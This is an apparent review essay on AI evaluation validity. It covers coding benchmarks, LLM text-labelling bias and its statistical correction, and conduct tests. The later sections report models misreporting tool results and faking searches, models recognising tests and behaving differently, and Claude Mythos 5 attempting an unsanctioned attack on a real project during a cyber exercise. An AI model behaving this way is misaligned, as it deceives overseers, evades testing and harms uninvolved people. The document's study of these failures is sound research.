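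The developers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI, but they thought it was making them faster, so any resulting bias would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one. The setting is a bigger limitation. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the projects very well, so a model could help them less than it could help a newcomer.

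METR notes that leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which made the slowdown surprising. The slowdown is slightly less surprising if maintainers would have rejected many of those solutions.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten developers from the first trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for 47 new developers (interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer).

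METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that might take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

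Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours and the other three to one hour, a total saving of 34%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

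One remedy METR proposed was to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't hold back tasks. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task with an easily measured result, the kind of work on which automated scores are least likely to mislead.

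Companies may lose some of the time that developers save with AI to extra code review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. We would expect this if agents often produce code that works but isn't ready to merge.

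### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

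The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. In one problem from the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that writes a good fix but gives the function another name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't describe. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three.

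About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed even if the 362 that OpenAI did not audit are all sound. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training, since the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added the `edit_only` parameter, which the tests required but the problem description left out. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text.

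If the 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best models were already close to that, so further gains would increasingly have reflected memorization. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder one built in a similar way.

METR had found that the tests accept bad patches, whereas OpenAI's main complaint was that they reject good ones. OpenAI's audit also casts doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a check of 27 issues, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. At that rate, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

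The best score on SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some broken ones. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem engineers named most often was tests that check too little, which may partly explain how models pass broken tasks. OpenAI traces many of the flaws to the use of old pull requests, whose authors wrote tests to check one particular change rather than every valid way of making it.

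### Benchmarks built on maintainers' standards

Newer benchmarks are meant to include the maintainer's judgment in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A patch that fails any requirement marked as a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score that also counts less important points, such as style.

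Ordinary tests check some of the requirements. Other tests check that the patch leaves unrelated files alone, or that the tests the model wrote fail on the old code, as they should if they detect the bug. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

In one task, the model must write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output is identical, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. The maintainer made this a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

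Opus 4.8 had the best results when the benchmark appeared in June 2026, scoring 34.3% on the hundred hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest fifty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, a revised version also gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, for example to look up the solution. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. It also put more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

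| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Model scores differ more on version 2.0, the stricter version. Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by about 10 points on version 1.1 and by 28 on version 2.0, so a buyer who relied on version 1.1 could have underestimated the difference between them.

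*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports higher scores on 100 tasks written by practising engineers. Its grading also includes blockers for anything a maintainer would refuse to merge. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but on 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts.

Current models are much better at meeting maintainers' standards than the models METR studied. FrontierCode gives a patch zero if it fails a blocker and at most 100% otherwise, so Opus 5.5's average of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of its patches cleared every blocker. METR's maintainers would have merged patches for about 23% of problems, and those problems were far smaller. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, while the median reference solution in ExpertCrowd-SWE changes 471.

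It is harder to say whether the gap between passing tests and being acceptable has narrowed. Measuring the gap requires both results for the same patches, and these benchmarks combine them into one score. They also replace a maintainer's reading of each patch with rules written in advance, some of which a language model applies. This removes the inconsistency METR had to correct for, but it fixes one maintainer's preferences in place, and the rules can be stricter than real practice. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models released this year.

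A maintainer's decision is itself a proxy for what users of the software want. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches by coding agents that were intended to speed up open-source programs. Acceptance varied with the agent's track record in the project, how often the project had merged other AI patches, and whether the patch removed or added code. The study detected no link between acceptance and the tests or speed measurements that came with the patch. It recommends that maintainers reproduce the claimed speed-up before they decide.

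## Accurate text labels that lead to wrong research conclusions

Social scientists often use language models to label large collections of text. A political scientist might have a model mark thousands of social media posts as hostile or harmless, then test whether one party's supporters write more hostile posts than another's. Labelling is the downstream task, and the intended impact is a correct conclusion about the two groups. Nobody reads thousands of labels one by one, the way a maintainer can read a patch and reject it if it is bad.

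In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model. Only a handful mentioned that labelling errors could lead to wrong statistical conclusions.

### How 90% accuracy can create a false difference

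Suppose two groups write 1,000 posts each, and 300 posts in each group are hostile. A model labels 90% of the 2,000 posts correctly, but most of its mistakes are false alarms about group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 300 | 300 |
| Hostile posts the model misses | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless posts it labels hostile | 10 | 170 |
| Posts it labels hostile in total | 300 | 460 |
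| Accuracy | 98% | 82% |

The model labels 46% of group B's posts and 30% of group A's as hostile, although the true rates are equal. This false gap of 16 percentage points is about seven times its standard error, so it would be highly significant in any ordinary test. Labelling more posts would make the false result look more certain.

This is differential labelling error, meaning that the error rate differs between the groups the researcher is comparing. Errors that occur equally often in both groups do less damage. If the model mislabelled a random 10% of each group's posts, real rates of 40% and 20% would appear as 42% and 26%. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 16, but the errors would not create a difference where none existed.

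Differential error occurs in practice. Törnberg (2026) collected more than 4 million judgments from 19 models for *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. When the same sentence appeared in African American Vernacular English instead of Standard American English, 18 of the models rated it more toxic and all 19 rated it angrier. In another experiment, 18 models rated texts as more aggressive when the texts contained names associated with Black people. A study that used these models to compare online communities could mistake the models' bias for a difference in how people behave.

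In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) use a simulation to show that a less accurate labeller can distort a research estimate less than a more accurate one. They created 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the log odds of a side effect by 1.0. With a labeller that was 85% accurate and made random errors, the estimated effect was 0.62. A second labeller was 93.6% accurate but missed 25% of the side effects in treated patients and only 1% in untreated patients, and the estimate fell to 0.37. A third was 93.8% accurate but missed side effects mostly in untreated patients, and the estimate was 1.43.

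Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 when trained people scored the pupils' essays, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across eight models. Random scoring noise would explain some of the fall. If effects are in standard deviations and a model's scores are the human scores plus noise, the effect shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the two sets of scores. The model with the largest effect had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, so noise alone would have reduced its estimate to about 0.29, but the actual estimate was 0.35. The model that agreed best with people, with a correlation of 0.73, gave a smaller effect, so a researcher who chose a model by its agreement with human scorers would not have got the estimate closest to the human one.

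In their other reanalysis, of Russian state television, the choice of model could reverse the result. The original study found that reports tended to credit officials for good economic news. Some models reproduced this finding, while others suggested that the reports tended to blame officials for bad news.

### How often the conclusions are wrong

Baumann and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale. They took 37 labelling tasks, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, from 21 published datasets. Eighteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, were given several prompts per task and produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

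They ran each test on the human labels and again on the model's labels, and treated the human result as correct. A false positive is a statistically significant difference that appears only with the model's labels, and a false negative is one that appears only with the human labels. A result has the wrong sign if both differences are significant but point in opposite directions. If they point in the same direction but differ in size, the size is wrong. The headline measure leaves out errors of size and gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference:

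risk = (false positive rate + false negative rate + wrong-sign rate) / 2

| Labels from | False positive | False negative | Wrong sign | Risk | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% | 77% |
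| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% | – |

Stronger models miss fewer real differences, but GPT-4o produces false positives as often as the smallest Llama model. Random labels rarely produce them, because random errors fall equally on both groups. So the models' false positives must come largely from errors that differ between the groups, as in the invented example. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably label more accurately, but this pattern suggests greater accuracy may not remove the false positives.

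Statistics that Baumann and colleagues report for a later analysis imply that about 18% of their 1.4 million individual results were wrong. The 31% risk is higher than this share because it gives every task the same weight, and gives errors where there is a real difference the same weight as errors where there is none.

The researchers call this problem "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. It can happen by accident, but a dishonest researcher could also do it on purpose. In 94% of the cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, some combination reversed the direction. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could have manufactured a false positive in about 70% of cases.

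### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find which features of a test were associated with wrong conclusions. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 57% of the explained variation, the task for 21%, and how far the result was from the significance threshold for 10%. The model's accuracy on the task accounted for only 8%, and features of the prompt for less than 1%.

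These are shares of the variation the regression explained, which was only 15% of the total. The regression correctly predicted whether a conclusion would be right or wrong in 83% of cases, but always predicting "right" would have done almost as well. Researchers therefore can't use it to identify which of their results to distrust. The figure for prompts also understates their importance. The regression included only whether a prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed, but the best and worst prompts for a task typically differed in accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

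Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. Dallas Card, replying in the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, attributes this mainly to the threshold itself. If a p-value moves from 0.04 to 0.06, the conclusion changes even though the evidence is almost the same. A check by Baumann and colleagues partly answers this objection. In 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, the estimate from the model's labels differed significantly from the one based on human labels. The rest could be the borderline cases Card describes.

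Card also questions the hypotheses. About half came from automatic splits, such as posts with and without a certain word. Few researchers would test these, and the word may influence the model's label. Card would prefer to measure false positives with random splits, where no real difference can exist. But a model's errors would affect two random halves equally, so that test could not detect differential error.

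### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

A researcher can remove the bias by having people label a random sample of the same texts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the sample to estimate the model's average error and subtract it:

corrected estimate = mean of all machine labels + mean of (human label − machine label) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 60% of a large collection of posts as hostile. In a random sample that people also label, the model labels 62% as hostile and people label 50%. The corrected estimate is 60% + (50% − 62%) = 48%. This works whatever kind of mistakes the model makes, because the average error in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average error in the whole collection.

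The correction makes the estimate less precise than it seemed before. With n texts in the sample and N in the rest of the collection, the 95% interval is

corrected estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (human − machine)/n + variance of machine labels/N)

Suppose the sample has 200 posts, the rest of the collection has 10,000, and the model's errors in the sample are false alarms on 14% of posts and misses on 2%. The possible estimates are then:

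| Method | Share hostile | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels alone | 0.60 | ±1.0 |
| Human labels alone | 0.50 | ±6.9 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.48 | ±5.4 |

The narrow margin for the machine labels is misleading because it leaves out their bias. Using only human labels, it would take about 330 to reach a margin of ±5.4, so the 10,000 machine labels here add as much precision as about 130 more human labels would. Labelling a million more posts by machine would only narrow the margin to ±5.3, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample.

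If the model got more than about a quarter of these labels wrong, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a later version of the method avoids this by multiplying the machine labels by a weight. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a formula that sets the weight according to how well the machine labels predict the human ones. In the example, the weight is about 0.71, which gives an estimate of 0.49 with a margin of ±5.0.

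When comparing groups, researchers need to correct the estimate for each group separately. In the earlier table, the model's average error is zero for group A and 16 points for group B. Subtracting the overall average of 8 points from both would give 22% and 38%, leaving the false 16-point gap unchanged. For regressions, Angelopoulos and colleagues correct the coefficients themselves, which automatically accounts for differences in error between groups.

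### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a similar method for social science, called design-based supervised learning. It uses the human sample to train a small statistical model that predicts the human label from the machine label and other information about the text. Each prediction comes from a model trained on other texts, so that no text influences its own prediction. Every text in the human sample then gets a corrected label:

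corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

Texts outside the sample keep their prediction. If a post had a 2% chance of selection, a prediction of 0.7 and a human label of 0, its corrected label is 0.7 − 0.7/0.02, or −34.3. The corrected label isn't meaningful for a single post, but each post sampled at this rate represents 50, and the errors cancel on average. If the prediction is the machine label and every text has the same chance of selection, the average of the corrected labels equals the prediction-powered estimate.

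A researcher can give some texts a higher chance of selection, such as those from a small group, as long as the researcher knows every text's chance and none is zero. Choosing whichever texts are easiest to label would break this rule.

Egami and colleagues simulated labels that were 90% accurate and found that 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then used real data to test their correction, which combines model labels with some human labels. On a misinformation task, a model was 78% accurate, and intervals from its labels alone contained the true share less than 1% of the time. Correcting them with 100 human labels raised this to 96%. The typical error was then 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was 57% accurate, the correction lowered the typical error only from 5.0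 to 4.9.

### Do the corrections beat human labels alone?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels. With 100 human labels, using only those labels gave a false positive rate of about 10%. Mixing human and machine labels without a correction gave a rate of 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning lowered the rate substantially, and a related method, which has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong, lowered it to the usual 5%. But the corrected analyses missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels did better on average than any method involving a model, with an overall risk of about 20%.

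The small samples probably explain most of the missed differences. With 50 human labels in each group, split about evenly between hostile and harmless, a difference must be about 28 percentage points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The uncorrected analysis detects more differences because it treats every machine label as correct, which also causes its false positives.

It is harder to explain why the corrections did worse than human labels alone. Card found this surprising, since in theory they should usually do better. An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025), compared the corrections directly on four datasets with four labelling models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its results were closer to the theory. On average, both corrections came closer than a small expert sample to the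 estimates from a fully expert-labelled dataset. Design-based supervised learning was usually the better of the two, but on one dataset it did worse than the expert sample alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far an estimate was from the reference, while Baumann and colleagues recorded whether it fell on the right side of the significance threshold. An estimate can move closer to the reference and still be on the wrong side of the threshold. Sample size may also matter, since Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found the corrections unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Card cites a study by Yang, Xu and colleagues in which design-based supervised learning usually needed 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helped.

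These numbers cast doubt on the rule in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) that experts typically need to label only 5% to 10% of the texts. That would be 5,000 to 10,000 labels for a collection of 100,000 texts, but only 50 to 100 for a collection of 1,000, which is too few for the corrections to be stable.

A model labels a post "hostile" whether it is 55% or 99% sure. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping these probabilities makes analyses that combine human and machine labels more efficient.

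Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, replace the human labels with labels from at least three imperfect sources, such as different language models. Their method estimates each source's error rate from the pattern of agreement among them. It assumes that the sources' errors are independent once the analysis accounts for the true label and measured features of the text, such as its difficulty. This is a strong assumption because different models often make the same mistakes. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families, and researchers can partly test the assumption if they have more than three sources. But if every model labels a dialect as hostile, their agreement will make those labels appear accurate.

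### When the human label is the wrong target

Both corrections that use human labels estimate what the researcher would have found if people had labelled every text. If the people labelling the sample also mistake a dialect for hostility, the human-minus-machine difference will be close to zero and the correction will leave the bias in place. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate human labels, which may not be feasible to obtain in some settings.

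The same problem affects the error rates in the LLM hacking study. Baumann and colleagues removed texts that the human labellers disagreed on and treated the remaining labels as correct. Card points out that a strong model may sometimes be more reliable than the crowd workers or students who labelled the original data, so some of the model's "wrong" conclusions may be right.

Better labellers would help with mistakes of this kind, but not if the label measures something other than what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a school district used a model to rate 10,000 lessons and corrected the average with a random sample of expert ratings. The result would be an unbiased estimate of the average expert rating, but expert ratings are only weakly related to how much pupils learn. To estimate learning, the district would need to replace the expert ratings in the random sample with test results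 from the same classes. The model's ratings would then add little precision because they predict learning poorly.

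## Tests of a model's conduct and its conduct in use

A model that labels texts or writes code well may still mislead its users or go beyond its instructions. Developers therefore also test its conduct, including whether it tells the truth, refuses dangerous requests and stays within its limits. A school or hospital that relies on these tests wants to know how often the system it deploys will misbehave.

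Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that tests of a model by itself can't answer this. They describe deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model, S is the set-up around it, including its instructions, tools and interface, and C is the context, including the users, the task and any oversight. Suppose two clinical systems use the same model. One passes a question about drug interactions straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering. The two systems will behave differently, but a test of the model alone would give them the same score.

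The argument is sound, but it leaves open how much S and C matter. If they had little effect in practice, a model's score would still be a good guide.

### What alignment benchmarks score

In the same paper, which appeared in May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks, most of them well-known tests of alignment in the broad sense of doing what people intend. Two trained coders from outside the team scored each benchmark's documentation on eight dimensions. A 0 meant that the benchmark did not measure the property, a 1 that it did so partly or incidentally, and a 2 that it measured the property explicitly. Counting up their scores gives this table:

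| Property | Benchmarks scoring 1 or 2 | Benchmarks scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying an unclear request | 6 | 1 |
| Letting the user steer how the model works | 1 | 0 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | 7 | 4 |
| Establishing a shared understanding | 6 | 2 |
| Sharing the work of fixing misunderstandings | 2 | 1 |
| Adapting to the individual user | 2 | 1 |
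| Realistic workflow, rules and oversight | 11 | 1 |

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. With so many zeros, they would have agreed on a little over half by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1.

None of the benchmarks scores whether a reply helps the user check it, for example by stating how uncertain the answer is, what it assumes or where to find evidence. One coder gave HELM, a large collection of tests, partial credit for its measures of explanation, but the final score was 0 because those measures serve researchers rather than users. A benchmark that scores only whether answers are correct would not detect a problem seen in the UK trial of medical advice, where people who got several suggestions from a chatbot chose among them barely better than at random.

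τ-bench tests whether a model can serve customers while following a company's policies. It was the only benchmark to receive any credit for steering, scoring 1 because the model works through a structured process, but it does not test whether the customer can redirect that process.

Tests built from real conversations still have these gaps. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two models and vote for the better one, got partial credit on four dimensions. Arena-Hard, which takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but scores single replies, got partial credit on only one.

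A zero in the audit means only that a benchmark does not score a property, and models may still have it. Some of the zeros are unsurprising, since MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard were designed to test knowledge and reasoning rather than help with checking. Vishwarupe and colleagues took their dimensions from research on how people work with computers and accept that a rubric based on other safety concerns would produce a different audit.

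### The same instruction with three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested whether the set-up matters by giving 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Twelve of the questions left out something important, and three were complete. Each model answered every question in four set-ups, for a total of 180 conversations. The first was a plain chatbot. In the other three, the researchers told the model to ask for missing information, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and explain how to check the answer.

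Two raters who did not know which set-up had produced a conversation scored it from 0 to 2. These are the average scores for helping the user check the answer, on the 12 incomplete questions:

| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask first | Plan first | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

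The instruction to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score to the maximum and made no difference to GPT-4o's. A buyer who tested the chatbots without the instruction would have ranked Llama 4 Scout well ahead of Claude, but with it Claude was far better.

Each average comes from only 12 conversations, which is enough to establish the large effect on Claude Opus 4.7, at least for questions like these. All 12 replies got the top score, and if we treat them as independent, the true share of top-scoring replies would be at least about 74%. For GPT-4o, the difference between two set-ups has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points, depending on how the individual scores were spread. This rules out an improvement as large as Claude's 1.58 points, but not a modest one. The differences between Llama's averages could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

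The GPT-4o result is also odd, because the instruction asked for almost exactly what the raters were scoring. The paper includes an example conversation, from outside the blinded study, in which GPT-4o follows the same kind of instruction and gets a 2. The wording used in the study may have worked poorly for GPT-4o, or a technical fault may have kept the instruction from reaching it. Repeating the test with several wordings would help settle this.

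The experiment shows that a set-up can matter a great deal and that its effect can depend on the model. It can't show how common such differences are, since it covered three models and one version of each instruction. It also had no users, so we don't know whether anyone given the more helpful replies would have caught more mistakes.

### Forecasting misconduct before release

A direct way to validate a conduct test is to use it to forecast how often a model will misbehave, then release the model and count how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for models in the GPT-5 series, as reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

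The researchers took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a separate GPT-5 grader checked it for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as hateful content or misreporting what a tool had returned. After the new model's release, the same grader checked real conversations with it. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts before looking at the real rates of misconduct, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

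The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misconduct | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

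The forecast caught the threefold rise in misreported tool results. For the last two rows, it predicted a fall and the rate rose.

Across three releases, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misconduct are always more common than others, so even a crude forecast will correlate well. For the 20 categories with GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. In Williams and colleagues' preregistered test, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change (p = 0.66).

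The forecasts did better in categories where the rate changed by at least half, coming closer than the old rate in 8 of 11. Those are the changes a developer most needs to know about, but before release the developer doesn't know which categories will change that much.

Williams and colleagues also compared their method with a test that OpenAI already used in its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The older test uses prompts that had previously provoked misconduct. Among the 13 large changes that both methods covered, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the older test in 7. Three of the older test's misses were on extremist content. No model in the series had failed any of those prompts, so the test could not show a change. In use, however, the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also had a perfect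 score on prompts about non-violent crime. Based on earlier models' results, that score implied a rate of 0.7 in use, but the actual rate was 11.4.

The new method's biggest error was for the calculator behaviour, which was 21 times as common as forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The rerun should have reproduced the real rates if the test environment matched the real one, but it did not for the categories with the largest errors. Switching from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors therefore came mostly from the set-up (S in Vishwarupe and colleagues' terms) rather than the context (C).

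The real rates also come from GPT-5's grading. If the grader overlooks a subtle lie before release, it will probably overlook the same lie afterwards, and the forecast will look accurate. The sample also excluded business customers, coding work and conversations with attached files. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in it.

Outside groups can use a weaker version of the method. With public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

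A model's conduct is harder to predict in a long task than in a single reply because its early actions affect what it encounters later. After incidents with a model that works for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures it had seen. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer conduct in production. This suggests that tests can track real conduct if they closely copy real failures, although they may miss failures of a kind not yet seen.

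### When a model recognises a test

Results are harder to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The measured rate of misconduct is then

test rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the share of tests the model recognises, a is its rate of misconduct in those tests, and b is its rate in the rest. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. Its misconduct rate across all tests is 2%. In real use, which the model rarely mistakes for a test, the rate will be close to 10%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the rate across all tests will fall to 0.5% even if conduct in use stays the same.

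Ordinary tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones.

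A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so without being asked while it works. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests, depending on the type of test, and in 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected alignment test results.

More realistic tests would help. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate the responses of software tools. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared one real run with one simulated run and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model access to the original run, the code and examples of real tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

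A model may also believe that its surroundings are simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model may misbehave more in a test than it would in use, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. But models sometimes hold this belief in real use too. The paper cites OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports such reasoning in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

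### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

Järviniemi and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and in its reasoning it described the maintainer as simulated. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

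Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but this is not an estimate of how often the model would do such things for ordinary users. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access on and some safety filters off.

Järviniemi and colleagues then recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They restarted the model just before the attack, with up to 16 additions to the summary of its earlier work. The additions indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs the researchers let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it whether attacking would harm a real person.

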